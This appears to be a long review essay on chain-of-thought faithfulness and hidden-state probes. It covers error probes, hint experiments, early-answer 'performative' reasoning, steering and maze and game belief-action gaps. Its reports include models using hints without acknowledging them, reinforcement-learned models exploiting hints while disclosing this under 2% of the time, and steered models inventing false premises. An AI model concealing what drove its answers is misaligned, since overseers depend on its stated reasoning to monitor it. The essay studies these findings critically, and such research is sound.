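The fourth test copied hidden states from a correct attempt into a new run on the same problem. This lowered the 3B model's accuracy from 65% to 35%, and an equal blend of the two states lowered it to zero. But the two attempts contain different text, so a state from one may not fit the other. Incoherent output is therefore weak evidence about the error signal. In the 7B model, subtracting the error direction raised accuracy from 33% to 47%. The percentages match 15 runs, so the gain is only two right answers.

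All four tests measure success by accuracy, which is a demanding standard for an error signal because a signal that something is wrong doesn't contain the right answer. If the model used the signal, it might first express less confidence, check its work or decline to answer. A more direct test would strengthen the signal and measure whether the model's stated confidence falls.

### How one probe can succeed and fail on the same runs

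Goel and colleagues control for difficulty by pairing each problem that has a planted error with a correct version of the same problem. Their probe could detect the errors but not predict which ones would lead to a wrong answer. These results are compatible because they involve different comparisons.

Suppose a problem begins with 3 boxes of 4 pens, and the planted step says there are 13 pens. The next question is how many remain after 2 are given away. A model that accepts the 13 answers 11, while one that recalculates answers 10. Imagine eight such runs with these probe scores:

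| Run | Probe scores |
|---|---|
| No planted error | 0.03, 0.05, 0.08, 0.10 |
| Planted error, model recovers | 0.92, 0.98 |
| Planted error, model fails | 0.94, 0.96 |

Every run with an error scores higher than every run without one, so the AUROC for detection is 1.0. To predict failure, we compare only the last two rows. Of the four pairs, the failed run scores higher in two (0.94 and 0.96 against 0.92) and lower in two, which gives an AUROC of 0.5. The probe detects a wrong number in the text, but whether the model will build on that number depends on something the probe's score doesn't capture.

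The detection result is fairly robust. Goel and colleagues used five kinds of error, including off-by-one answers and answers in the wrong unit, and a probe trained on four kinds still detected the fifth with an AUROC above 0.91 in every model. The failure result is less certain. Goel and colleagues used the detection probe for both tasks instead of training one to predict failure, so another probe might do better. The percentages also correspond to only 86 problems per condition. The models solved at most 31% of these when no error was planted, and only the solved problems could count as spoiled by a planted error, so the estimates rest on few cases.

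The models' replies gave almost no sign of the errors. In 258 runs each, the four models without thinking mode never hedged. When the prompt required a confidence score, they gave almost only the highest or lowest score, and answers with either score were wrong about equally often. Thinking mode did not close the gap between the hidden states and the replies either, but the replies were very short, so that comparison is a weak test.

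Goel and colleagues also intervened when the probe detected an error. In Qwen2.5-3B, telling the model to recheck its work changed no outcomes in 65 runs. Having it recalculate the earlier step fixed 21 wrong answers but made 16 right ones wrong. Across the models, recalculating reduced the share of runs where the probe fired from at least 96% to between 32% and 39%, without a matching gain in accuracy. Removing the signal that the probe detects was therefore not enough to correct the answers, which supports treating it as mainly diagnostic.

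In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict failure in Qwen3 models in thinking mode. The main probe predicted whether an answer was right with an AUROC of 0.81, only slightly better than the 0.77 to 0.78 of a classifier that used features of the text, such as how often the model backtracked.

The researchers also sampled continuations from points along each failed chain to find where it went wrong. In some chains, the model could still reach the right answer until one decisive mistake, and in others it could do so to the end. In the 8B model, the probe rated 81% of the chains with a decisive mistake as probably correct, compared with 47% of the others. If the probe measured the model's awareness of its own mistakes, we would expect it to do best on the chains with a decisive mistake, but it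 did worse on them.

A second probe, trained on the same hidden states but with different labels and a different design, ranked the two kinds of failure in the opposite order. A single probe's score is therefore weak evidence that a model has one general "error signal".

### Why a patch can repair an answer when an error signal can't

Patching readily changed answers, so the patched states evidently contained something the model could use. This included at least a tendency to start calculating and, in some cases, information about the particular question. The error signals could be read from the hidden states but had little control over the answers, and acting on these signals rarely improved the answers.

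However, a patch replaces a whole hidden state, with thousands of numbers that affect how the model continues, while removing an error signal changes the state along only one direction. Within a single study, Ding and Zhang found that replacing a late hidden state worked far better than pushing along one direction. Steering also failed to correct the answers reliably in the triage study. The difference in results may therefore depend on how much of the state the researchers changed, as well as on the kind of information they targeted.

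One could connect the two lines of work by applying an error probe to every token of a failed chain and then patching each hidden state into a direct run. If the states with low error scores were the ones that led to right answers, the error signal would at least identify usable information. Each state would have to be compared only with others from the same problem, because differences in difficulty between problems could otherwise produce the same pattern.

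The most restrictive prompt in these experiments forbade the model to show any steps, and it reduced Llama's accuracy on GSM8K from 84.6% to 8.7%. Successful patches mostly worked by getting the model to write out its calculation, so this direct prompt had probably kept the model from working out the answer in the first place. The failed chains came from a different prompt, which fixed only the form of the final answer and left the steps open. If those chains contained usable information, a structured scaffold was not the reason the model failed to use it.

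## Hints and early answers: what the written reasoning leaves out

The studies of triage, unanswerable questions and failed chains tested for information that a model has but does not use. Hint experiments test instead for information that changes the answer but is not mentioned in the written reasoning. The two are easy to confuse because information is missing from the text in both cases.

In the travel example, suppose the hidden states contain the fact that the second train leaves too early. There are then four possibilities:

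| | Reasoning mentions the departure time | Reasoning omits it |
|---|---|---|
| The time affects the verdict | Used and stated | Used but not stated |
| The time does not affect the verdict | Stated but not used | Neither used nor stated |

A scaffold that makes a model ignore what it represents would move cases from the top row to the bottom row. Hint experiments compare the two cells in the top row.

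### Inferring that a model used a hint

The best-known figures come from a 2025 study in which Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions. Young reports in *Lie to Me* (2026) that when a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. When reinforcement learning led models to exploit hints more often, they acknowledged doing so less than 2% of the time.

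Young repeated the experiment with 12 open models and 498 questions from MMLU and GPQA Diamond. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each of six hints, all pointing to the same wrong option. In one hint, a Stanford professor favoured the option, and in another, the model itself had chosen it in an earlier conversation. Three others put the option in an answer-key tag, described it as the answer the automated grader expected, or claimed it came from unauthorised access to the answer key. The sixth added no text but listed the option first.

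Young counted a hint as used if the model's answer changed from a different option to the hinted one. The disclosure rate is then

disclosure rate = replies that used the hint and acknowledged it / all replies that used the hint

This method needs no probe, because the two prompts differ only in the hint. It can count a few accidental changes as uses of the hint, since any extra text may change an unsure model's answer. Suppose a hint moves 20 answers out of 100 to the hinted option and a total of 4 to the two other options. Random switching then seems to add about 2 answers per option, so about 2 of the 20 apparent uses are accidents in which the model had no influence to disclose. Young's rule does not correct for this, but the error is probably small. In similar experiments, *Catching rationalization in the act* (Mirtaheri and Belkin, 2026) found that models rarely switched to an option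 that the hint did not favour.

Disclosure rates in Young's study ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. DeepSeek-R1 reached 74.8%, almost twice the rate that Chen and colleagues found. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model.

The measured disclosure rate also depends heavily on the judge. Young mainly used Claude Sonnet 4 to judge whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A second method first searched for telltale phrases and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of other models. For Qwen3.5-27B, the two methods gave disclosure rates of 68.3% and 98.9% on the same replies. They differed most on the professor hint, with rates of 53.9% and 97.3% across all models. A chain of thought might mention that a professor favours B and then defend B entirely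 on other grounds. The phrase search would count that as disclosure, but a strict judge would not. The 25% and 39% figures therefore can't show how honest reasoning models are in general.

### Hints that appear in the thinking but not in the answer

Reasoning models produce two texts, a long chain of thought and a shorter reply to the user. Young's *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compares them in 10,506 cases from the same experiment where a model followed a hint to a wrong answer. Words related to the hint appeared only in the chain of thought in 55.4% of cases, in both texts in 32.4%, only in the reply in 0.5%, and in neither in 11.8%.

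Models differed widely in how often they mentioned the hint in their thinking but not in their answer. Step-3.5-Flash did this in 94.7% of cases, compared with 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B. GPT-OSS-120B referred to the hint in 93.0% of its thinking texts but in none of its 819 answers. The kind of hint also mattered, as models often repeated the professor's opinion in the answer but rarely said they were following a supposed earlier answer of their own.

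Young's first paper suggests that models systematically suppress the acknowledgement. The data don't establish that, because the prompt told models to select exactly one answer, which encourages a short reply with little explanation. The keyword search also favours the longer text, because its terms include ordinary words such as "source", "pattern" and "evaluation", which are more likely to appear by accident in thousands of tokens of thinking than in a few lines of answer. Counting the same words in the runs without hints would show how many matches are accidental.

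Young also calculates that if mentions in the thinking and the answer were independent, the hint would appear only in the thinking in 6,194 cases. The actual number was 5,820, so models were more likely to mention a hint in the answer when they had mentioned it while thinking, which is not what one would expect from selective suppression.

Even if nothing is being suppressed, the finding is a practical reason to read the thinking as well as the answers. The answers leave out most of these hints, but the thinking contains some trace of most of them. GPT-4o's warnings about flawed requests also often appeared only in the reasoning field.

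### Newer models and information from tools

*Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and GLM 5.2. It gave them evidence of what the user believes instead of hints about the right answer. In one scenario, the model helps with a county vote on resettling refugees, and the evidence reveals whether the user is liberal or conservative. The evidence came either in the user's message or from a tool, such as an email search. It was either a plain summary or raw material from which the model had to infer the preference.

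The researchers counted a preference as disclosed only if the chain of thought stated an intention to tailor the answer to it. All 15 models disclosed preferences less often when the evidence came from a tool than when it came from the user, and less often when they had to infer the preference. The gap between tool and user evidence ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1 32B.

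Some of this apparent concealment may be coincidence. Gema and colleagues count an answer as following the user's preference if it takes the user's side and the model had not firmly committed to a position when it answered without the evidence. But each question has two sides, so a model that ignored the evidence and picked a side at random would agree with the user about half the time. Answers matched the preference in 43% to 58% of cases, depending on how the evidence arrived. Given the 43%, some answers appear to have taken neither side, so the rate expected by chance is probably below half but unlikely to be negligible. A better measure would be how much more often the model takes side A when the user favours A than when the user favours B, similar to the selectivity score in the car wash tests.

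The study also tested an instruction, much like a scaffold, that told the model to attribute every relevant piece of information to its source and explain how each source shaped the answer. The researchers measured how often an answer followed the preference without any mention of this in the chain, and compared the rate for preferences from tools with the rate for those from user messages. The instruction did not reliably make models disclose their sources. It narrowed the gap in seven models and widened it in four. In four of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because undisclosed use of the user's own message increased. Only GLM 5.2 and the two DeepSeek V4 models improved by disclosing more of what came from tools, or by following it less often.

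### Is an incomplete explanation unfaithful?

An explanation can leave out an influence and still describe the rest of the reasoning accurately. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue that hint studies mistake incompleteness for unfaithfulness. The three small models they tested did not mention the hint in at least 80% of the cases where it changed the answer. They then replaced those chains of thought with three dots. In many settings this changed more than 20% of the answers, so the text had influenced some answers even though it did not mention the hint.

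They also split the hint's effect in two. Let p(prompt, chain) be the probability the model gives to the hinted option:

direct effect = p(hinted prompt, original chain) − p(plain prompt, original chain)

indirect effect = p(plain prompt, chain written with the hint) − p(plain prompt, original chain)

Suppose a professor's hint favours B, and the model writes three arguments for B without mentioning the professor. If those arguments make B more likely even after the researchers delete the hint, part of the hint's influence passed through the text. For the professor hint, this indirect effect was above zero in all three models on every task, so the written reasoning partly shaped the answer and didn't only justify it afterwards.

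This is good evidence that the chain helps produce the answer, but a chain can do that without being faithful, that is, without reporting what determined the answer. In the example, the arguments for B do help produce the answer, but the model wrote them because of a professor it never mentions, so a reader would still have the wrong idea of why it chose B.

Zaman and Srivastava's other argument is weaker. They sampled many chains per question and asked how often at least one in *k* attempts mentioned the hint. For Gemma 3 4B with the professor hint, this reached almost 90% at 16 attempts. However, if each chain has an independent chance *q* of mentioning the hint, then

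chance of at least one mention = 1 − (1 − q)^k

With k = 16, a *q* of 13% gives about 90%. A model that fails to mention the hint in seven replies out of eight would therefore look almost fully transparent by this measure, although a user normally sees only one reply. The language model that judged the chains was also unreliable (36% precision, 31% recall), but the three-dots results held when the researchers used only chains without any hint words.

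### When a model keeps reasoning after it has an answer

A chain can also fail to mention that the model already favours an answer. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, call a chain "performative" if the model is already strongly confident in its final answer but continues to write as though it were still deciding. They studied DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B by trying to predict the final answer from each part of the chain in three ways:

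- A probe read the hidden states of all the tokens so far.
- The researchers interrupted the chain and made the model answer at once.
- Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text and named the answer it pointed to, or said that the text did not yet indicate one.

The probe learned how much weight to give each token, because a linear probe on one token at a time was only 31.85% accurate, compared with 25% for guessing. If the probe or the interrupted model identifies the answer long before the text monitor can, the text lags behind the model's internal state.

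To measure the lag, Boppana and colleagues compared how fast the probe's and the monitor's accuracy rose along the chain. On easy questions, the rates differed widely because the probe was accurate from the start and had little room to improve, while the monitor started low and caught up. On hard questions, the two rose together.

The researchers also stopped the reasoning once the probe's confidence reached a set threshold, and used its prediction as the answer. According to their abstract, this reduced token use by up to 80% on MMLU and 30% on GPQA-Diamond. The table combines the difference in slope with the reductions listed in *Reasoning Theater*, a summary by Goodfire, the company where most of the researchers work. The reductions for DeepSeek-R1 use a confidence threshold of 95%.

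| Model and questions | Difference in slope | Tokens saved | Accuracy compared with the full chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 67.7% | 96.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 33.4% | 100.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, MMLU | 0.435 | 61.3% | 94.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 26.1% | 98.2% |

MMLU consists largely of questions a model can answer from memory, while GPQA-Diamond more often requires several steps. When asked what "New World Order" meant, DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through the four options three times, although the probe's confidence in the eventual answer was above 90% from the start. On a question about Python, the probe favoured one option until step 38, when the model's reasoning identified the question as being about Python 3. The text and the probe's prediction then both changed.

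The extra reasoning on easy questions had some use, because stopping early lost about 3% to 5% of the accuracy on MMLU. Some lag at the start is also unavoidable. When a model can answer at once, a reader can't know its answer until it writes something, however honest the chain will be. Goodfire says that "performative" does not imply deception.

Phrases such as "wait" were a better sign of real uncertainty, though less so than the abstract suggests. According to the abstract, these turning points occur "almost exclusively" in responses where the probe's prediction shifts a lot. But in DeepSeek-R1's answers to MMLU questions, they were only about twice as common when the probe's confidence fell below 90% at some point (4.5% of steps) as when it stayed at or above 90% throughout (2.0%).

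These cases belong in the top row of the first table. The answer the probe reads early is the one the model eventually gives, so the model has not ignored it.

### Steering the answer, and the reasons with it

In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested whether a model's final answer could be predicted before it wrote any reasoning. They gave five models, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, yes-or-no questions such as whether a sentence about sport was plausible. A probe on the last token of the prompt predicted the final answer with an AUROC above 0.9 on most tasks. The AUROC was only 0.69 to 0.88 on logical deduction, where writing out the reasoning raised accuracy by about 10 points on average.

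The researchers then steered each model along the probe's direction while it wrote. This changed more answers than steering in random directions by the same amount, and the reasoning often changed to match the new answer. In one case, a model had correctly rejected a sentence about the footballer Lionel Messi, but when steered, it wrote that Messi was a basketball player and accepted the sentence. In other cases, the model still gave true premises but drew a conclusion that did not follow from them.

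The invented premises are the most interesting part because they show a model building an argument for an answer that the researchers had pushed it towards. It's less clear that the models' answers were fixed before the reasoning began. The researchers steered every token, including those of the final answer, so the steering may have partly forced the answer word directly. When they instead replaced the chain on the anachronism task with a misleading one, every model changed more than half of its answers, so the early preferences were hardly firm. Steering also had little success in the one reasoning model they tried.

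Mirtaheri and Belkin used probes to study early answers and hints together. They gave Qwen3-8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B a hint for every option of each question. They call a reply "motivated" if the model switches to the hinted option, "aligned" if it would have chosen that option anyway, and "resistant" if it keeps a different answer. They trained probes to pick out the motivated replies, using only chains of thought that did not mention the hint. The probes did about as well before the chain began as GPT-5 nano did after reading the whole chain, and they did better at the end of the chain.

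The probe at the end had to separate motivated from aligned replies, and it could partly do so by detecting wrong answers. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 four-option questions right without a hint, and follows half of the hints that contradict its answer:

- Aligned: 100 replies, one per question, of which 70 are right.
- Motivated: 150 replies, half of the other 300. Only 15 are right, because a contradicting hint can be correct only on the 30 questions that the model had got wrong.

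A probe that detected only whether the answer was right, and nothing about the hint, would then reach an AUROC of 0.80. The error probes for failed chains had a similar weakness. GPT-5 nano could also use the answer's correctness as a shortcut, but it is a small model and may be worse at spotting wrong answers.

A simpler test in the same study is more relevant to neglect. In Qwen and Gemma, a probe at the end of the chain was more than 86% accurate at identifying which option the hint had favoured, even when the model had not followed the hint. In those cases, ignoring the hint was usually the right thing to do.

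### Arithmetic computed along the way

Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026) found in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* that models solving short arithmetic problems work out the answer during the written reasoning, not in advance. If models always settled on an answer in advance, the written reasoning would matter little, and so would the format a scaffold imposes on it. A typical problem gives A = 1 + B and B = 2 + 3 and asks for A. The researchers trained a separate linear probe for each token and layer to read the value of each variable.

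In Qwen2.5-7B, the best probe before the chain found the value of A only 17.9% of the time. Guessing randomly among ten digits would be right 10% of the time, but some digits are more common than others. Probe accuracy was exactly 17.8% in five of the nine models tested, which suggests that those probes were just predicting the most common digit. During the chain, accuracy rose to between 93% and 100% in all nine models. The value of B, which takes one addition to compute, was partly readable before the chain, with 50.5% accuracy in Qwen2.5-7B.

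The probes may only have detected numbers that the model was about to write, but Kudo and colleagues also copied hidden states from one problem into another. Copying states from the later steps of the chain often made the model give the other problem's answer, while copying states from the problem statement had little effect. They kept the written chain fixed during this test, so it shows that the final answer depends on the chain rather than on a result stored earlier, but not whether the states over the problem statement influence what the model writes in the chain.

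Kudo and colleagues point out that the two sets of results are compatible. Cox and colleagues' probes did well on questions that a model can answer from general knowledge and worst on logical deduction, the task most like arithmetic. DeepSeek-R1 showed the same contrast between easy and hard questions. An answer tends to be present early when the model can produce it without working through steps, and to form during the chain of thought when it can't.

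Kudo and colleagues' prompt was itself a scaffold, because its three worked examples showed the model which equations to write. Some problems included a third variable, C = 4 + 5, that the question did not need and the examples left out. Probes recovered A and B almost perfectly once the model had worked them out, but never recovered C with more than 44% accuracy. So if a scaffold skips a step, the model may never represent that step's result in a form that probes can read. This matches the third row of the four-outcome table for the travel plans, where the scaffold stops the information from forming, rather than the row for neglect.

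### Measuring use instead of disclosure

The disclosure rate can't measure how often a model ignores hints, because it counts only the cases where the hint changed the answer. A model that ignored nine hints out of ten, but used and acknowledged the tenth, would score 100%. A model could also score zero without ignoring any hints, if it used them all and mentioned none.

Hint studies show that we can't assume a model ignored a fact just because its scaffolded chain omits it. Young cites a test by Cornish and Rogers on 445 logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If that pattern is general, chains will often omit the helpful facts that a good scaffold should help a model use. The edited checklists also showed that a fact can appear in a required field without influencing the answer.

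A better test would be to change the fact and see whether the answer changes. Suppose researchers take 100 travel plans that work and make the second train leave too early to catch. The model changes its verdict on 85 plans with the free-form prompt but on only 55 with the scaffold. The reasoning mentions the departure time in 40 runs under each prompt. The scaffold has made the model less responsive to the departure time, but counting mentions would not reveal this. Suppose instead that the verdict changes on 85 plans under both prompts, while mentions fall from 80 runs to 40 with the scaffold. The reasoning has become a worse guide to the verdict, but the model still uses the departure time as often as before.

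## Grid worlds and games: whether reasoning brings actions closer to beliefs

In a small maze, a program can calculate the best move from every square, so researchers can compare a model's move with the best one and with the information probes decode from its hidden states. Okcu and colleagues did this for the open reasoning model GPT-OSS-20B, before and after it reasoned. After reasoning, its moves were more consistent with the decoded information, even though that information had become harder to decode.

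The maze is a 9×9 grid with 39 open squares, a key, a goal, and a locked door that blocks the way to the goal. Each state consists of the agent's position, whether the agent holds the key, and whether the door is open, which gives 142 possible states. At every step the model receives the whole grid and whether it holds the key as text, but no record of earlier moves. It reasons in writing and then chooses up, down, left or right. A move into a wall or the locked door leaves the agent where it is. The main results cover 200 runs and 3,194 decisions.

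### The belief-action gap

The researchers trained separate probes for the agent's square, the key and the door. Together, the probes assign a probability to every state. The paper calls this distribution the agent's belief, although it is only information that the probes can decode.

To judge whether a move suits a belief, one also needs to know which states the model prefers. The researchers inferred this from its choices, a method called inverse reinforcement learning. They fitted a value g(s) to each state s, so that the model's moves would tend to lead to states with higher values. The gap is the expected value lost by the chosen move a, compared with the best single move under the belief:

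R = max over a′ of E[g(next(s, a′))] − E[g(next(s, a))]

Here next(s, a) is the state reached by making move a in state s, and E is the average over states, weighted by their decoded probabilities.

Suppose the probes give a 70% chance that the agent is on square P and a 30% chance that it is on square Q, and only two moves are possible:

| Move | Value from P | Value from Q | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
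| Up | 4 | 1 | 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 1 = 3.1 |
| Right | 2 | 3 | 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 3 = 2.3 |

If the model moves right, the gap is 3.1 − 2.3 = 0.8. The move may still be correct, because the probes could be wrong and the agent could be on Q.

A second quantity is the value of knowing the true state. An agent that knew its square would go up from P and right from Q, for an expected value of 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 3 = 3.7, which is 0.6 more than the expected value of the best single move. Adding this 0.6 to the gap gives a total expected loss of 1.4.

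### The result, and what a blurred belief does to it

The held-out rows cover states that the probes had not seen in training.

| Measurement | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Belief-action gap, all decisions | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Belief-action gap, held-out | 0.316 | 0.199 |
| Value of knowing the state, held-out | 0.384 | 0.472 |
| Total expected loss, held-out | 0.700 | 0.670 |
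| Exact square decoded, held-out | 34.8% | 13.1% |
| Decoded square at most one step away, held-out | 95.5% | 60.8% |
| Key possession decoded, held-out | 100% | 89.5% |
| Door status decoded, held-out | 100% | 88.6% |

The gap fell by 43% over all decisions and by 37% on states held out from probe training. The held-out figure is more trustworthy, because about three quarters of all decisions came from states used to train the probes.

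The model may still be able to determine its position despite the drop in decoding. The grid and the line about the key remain in the prompt, and the model can use them whenever it computes a new token, so the last tokens of the reasoning need not encode the same information again.

Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning made actions more consistent with beliefs without making the beliefs more precise. But a less precise belief can shrink the gap even if the action doesn't change. In the example, suppose the probed belief becomes less precise, with 50% on each square, while the move and the values stay the same. Moving up and moving right would then both have an expected value of 2.5, so the gap would drop from 0.8 to zero. The value of knowing the state would rise from 0.6 to 1.0.

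The results show the same pattern. On held-out states, the gap fell by 0.117, but the value of knowing the state rose by 0.088, offsetting three quarters of the improvement. Over all decisions, the total loss fell from 0.681 to 0.582, about half as much as the gap did. The total is a plain average over possible states, so blurring can raise or lower it. It may understate the improvement if the move suits the agent's true square but not the neighbouring squares that the probes confuse with it. Still, the total supports the paper's conclusion much less strongly than the gap does.

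### Two sets of measuring instruments

The researchers also fitted the probes and the value model separately for each condition. The value model predicted 29.2% of held-out moves before reasoning and 45.2% after, compared with 25% for random guessing. The moves before reasoning were very unevenly distributed, so always guessing the most common one might have done better than 29.2%. When a value model barely predicts the moves, many of them will look inconsistent with it, so part of the larger gap may come from this poor fit.

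The two fitted models may also measure the gap on different scales. Doubling all the values in a model would double every gap, and nothing guarantees that the models use the same scale. The gap fell at every fitting setting the researchers tried, which is reassuring but does not put the models on a common scale. Counting how many extra steps each move adds to the route would provide one.

The "before" move is also artificial, because the researchers forced GPT-OSS-20B to name a move straight after the prompt, without its usual reasoning. Its initial preferences leaned heavily towards "right". In decisions that ended in "right", that move had an average probability of 0.66 before reasoning, compared with 0.14 for "up" or "down" in decisions that ended in those moves. The large gap before reasoning may partly reflect this bias. The study compares free-form reasoning with a forced direct answer,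 and has no condition with a scaffold.

In a control using a separate maze with four rooms, the value model's accuracy rose from 45.4% to 96.0% when the researchers fitted it to the best moves instead of GPT-OSS-20B's own. This shows that the hidden states are sufficient for learning a good policy, but not that GPT-OSS-20B had worked one out and failed to follow it. The planning program supplied the best moves, so as long as the hidden states identify the agent's square, the value model can learn from those labels which squares are closer to the goal.

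### Reporting a wall and walking into it

Three decisions show the gap without relying on a value model. In each, the model moved towards a blocked square, although in a separate query it correctly identified that direction as blocked.

The three cases come from a set of 13 decisions that the researchers chose mostly because they were failures, so they can't be used to estimate how common this is. A direct question also points the model to one square, which it may not have checked when choosing its move. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong (2026)*, which pairs questions about a state with the decision made in it, warns that correct answers alongside a wrong action don't prove that the model failed only at deciding. The model may have been wrong about another fact that nobody asked about, such as which square a move leads to.

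In the same queries, the model correctly answered questions about neighbouring walls in every direction across 15 states. The probes were right 73% to 100% of the time, depending on the direction and on whether they were applied before or after reasoning. Asking the model therefore recovered more than probing it, unlike in the triage study, where the probe recovered more than the model's replies expressed.

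### Settling on a move halfway through

To see when the model settled on a move, the researchers interrupted 1,276 chains of thought at up to 80 points each and made it choose a move. They define the commitment point as the earliest point after which the preferred move never changes. The median commitment point was 49% of the way through the chain. The average probability of the eventual move rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of the chain to 0.92 in the last quarter.

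In 753 decisions, the researchers could also identify where the text settled on a move. The forced choice had almost always stabilised before that point, typically 523 tokens earlier. Reasoning models often settle early on answers to easy questions in a similar way. But the point of commitment can be identified only in hindsight, because even when the eventual move had a probability above 0.9, the preferred move changed later in 8.9% of cases. Some early commitments were probably lucky first guesses, since chains that ended in "right", the move initially favoured, settled earliest.

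The researchers then checked whether the preferred move changed because the model had corrected a mistake about its surroundings. For 46 decisions, they asked the model about the four neighbouring squares, the key and the door after each sentence of its reasoning. The preferred move changed 682 times, but at least one answer changed from wrong to right or right to wrong in only 14 of these cases. The model switched from a best move to a worse one 161 times, and all six answers were correct in 66 of those cases.

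These results suggest that knowing the immediate surroundings was not enough to choose good moves. A model can identify every adjacent wall and still head for a dead end. The questions did not cover the route to the goal, so the results do not show that the model knew the right move and failed to make it.

### Editing the text and editing the hidden states

Written reasoning strongly affected the chosen move. In 396 tests, the researchers combined the prompt from one decision with part of the reasoning from another that had ended in a different move. The move from the borrowed reasoning had an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67, compared with 0.13 to 0.17 for the move originally made from that prompt. The first tenth of the borrowed reasoning was enough to produce this effect. An instruction to ignore the mismatched reasoning changed the move in only 5.8% of cases.

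The researchers also added a sentence saying that a second look at the grid showed the model's second choice to be correct. This always changed the move when the eventual move had a probability below 0.7, and changed it 62.5% of the time when the probability was at least 0.95. A neutral sentence changed the move in 9.6% of cases.

The reasoning text could outweigh the correct grid, even though the grid was in the prompt throughout. If a scaffold makes a model write down its position or next move, a mistake in what it writes could therefore affect the action. Somov and colleagues found that models often ignored edits to their checklists, but those edits only implied a different answer, whereas the sentence in the maze test stated the move.

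Editing hidden states had much less effect. Steering them towards a chosen move worked no better than steering them in a random direction, as in several earlier cases. Replacing the hidden states of up to 12 tokens at one layer with those from another decision produced that decision's move 20.8% of the time.

This comparison between adding text and editing hidden states is unfair. The added sentence gave the model an answer and affected the computation at every layer, whereas the edits changed one layer at a few tokens, and the model could still use its earlier reasoning.

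Earlier, in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) copied hidden states between mazes that required different moves. Copying them at one layer never changed the model's move in 456 attempts, but copying them at all layers at once did. Hidden states can therefore control the model's move, but an edit at a single layer may be too narrow to show this.

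### Maps and plans before and after reasoning

Arghal and colleagues studied the same model in grids from 7×7 to 15×15, mostly without keys or doors. Their probes reconstructed the map by classifying each square as a wall, an open square, the agent or the goal. The accuracy of these probes fell from 75% before reasoning to 60% after, while the accuracy of a second kind of probe, which predicted the next move, rose from 41.5% to 66.5%.

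For sequences of five or more moves, however, the probe was more accurate before reasoning than after, although it predicted all five correctly in only 7.3% of cases (random guessing would manage 0.1%). The researchers suggest that reasoning shifts the model's representations from the overall map and long plans to the next action. This would also explain why the later study found location harder to decode after reasoning.

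But 66.5% is surprisingly low for the next move. According to the paper, the model has usually settled on its move by the end of the reasoning, so either the probe misses this information or the model retrieves it from its written reasoning when it answers. The same could be true of the map, so the drop from 75% to 60% does not establish that the model had less access to the map.

Arghal and colleagues also calculated the best moves on each map decoded before the model reasoned. On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were best on that map. Of the moves that were wrong in the real maze, 57.9% were right on the decoded map. This suggests that many failures came from acting sensibly on a mistaken belief rather than ignoring a correct one.

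The evidence for that diagnosis is weak, because the moves matched the real maze more often than they matched the decoded map. They matched the real maze about 87% of the time on average across grid sizes. When a move was wrong on the decoded map, it was right in the real maze in 61% to 87% of cases, depending on grid size. The model evidently had better information than the probe recovered. The 57.9% figure also needs a baseline, because if the decoded map puts the agent one square away from its true position, a move that is wrong in the real maze can easily be right on the decoded map by chance.

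In one variation of the maze, the researchers kept the key but removed the door, so the key had no use. The model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves were towards it. This resembles the over-applied constraints in the car wash tests. The researchers suspect that the model learned from its training data to associate keys with progress in games. The prompt could also be a cause, because the version printed for these mazes explains at length that the agent must get the key before it can open a door. Removing that explanation would help separate the two causes.

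### The payoff available from a decoded belief

Games let researchers measure how many points a model loses when its actions don't match its beliefs, without inferring its preferences. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) had three open models play repeated games with two actions, A and B, against an opponent that chose between them with fixed probabilities. They prompted each model with the payoffs and earlier rounds, and told it to reply with only a letter. They used a linear probe to estimate the opponent's probabilities from the model's hidden state just before the reply.

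The researchers calculated which action would earn the most if the probe's estimate were correct, and compared its payoff with the model's own. The calculated action earned more in about 95% of games. Llama 3.1 70B's own play closed only 34.4% of the gap between random play and the best possible payoff. If every game had equal stakes, that would correspond to giving the better action a probability of about 67%. Acting on the probe's estimate would have closed 96.2% of the remaining gap.

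In many of these games, however, the best action doesn't depend on the model's belief about the opponent. In the paper's example prompt, A earns 4.2 or 4.4 points and B earns 9.6 or 7.9, so B is better whatever the opponent does. The researchers drew all payoffs independently at random. A and B are therefore equally likely to be better against each of the opponent's two actions, and the same action is better against both in half of all games. A model that chooses the worse action in those games has failed to compare the payoffs or has based its choice on something else. A cleaner test of whether models ignore their beliefs would use only the games in which the best action depends on what the opponent does.

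The models' preference for the letter A is part of the explanation. When A was the best response to the decoded belief, they often gave it a probability above 0.9, but when B was best, they gave B a much lower probability. Listing B first did not remove the bias, so it came from the letter rather than the position. As in the triage tests, changing which letter labeled each option affected answers that should have depended only on the content.

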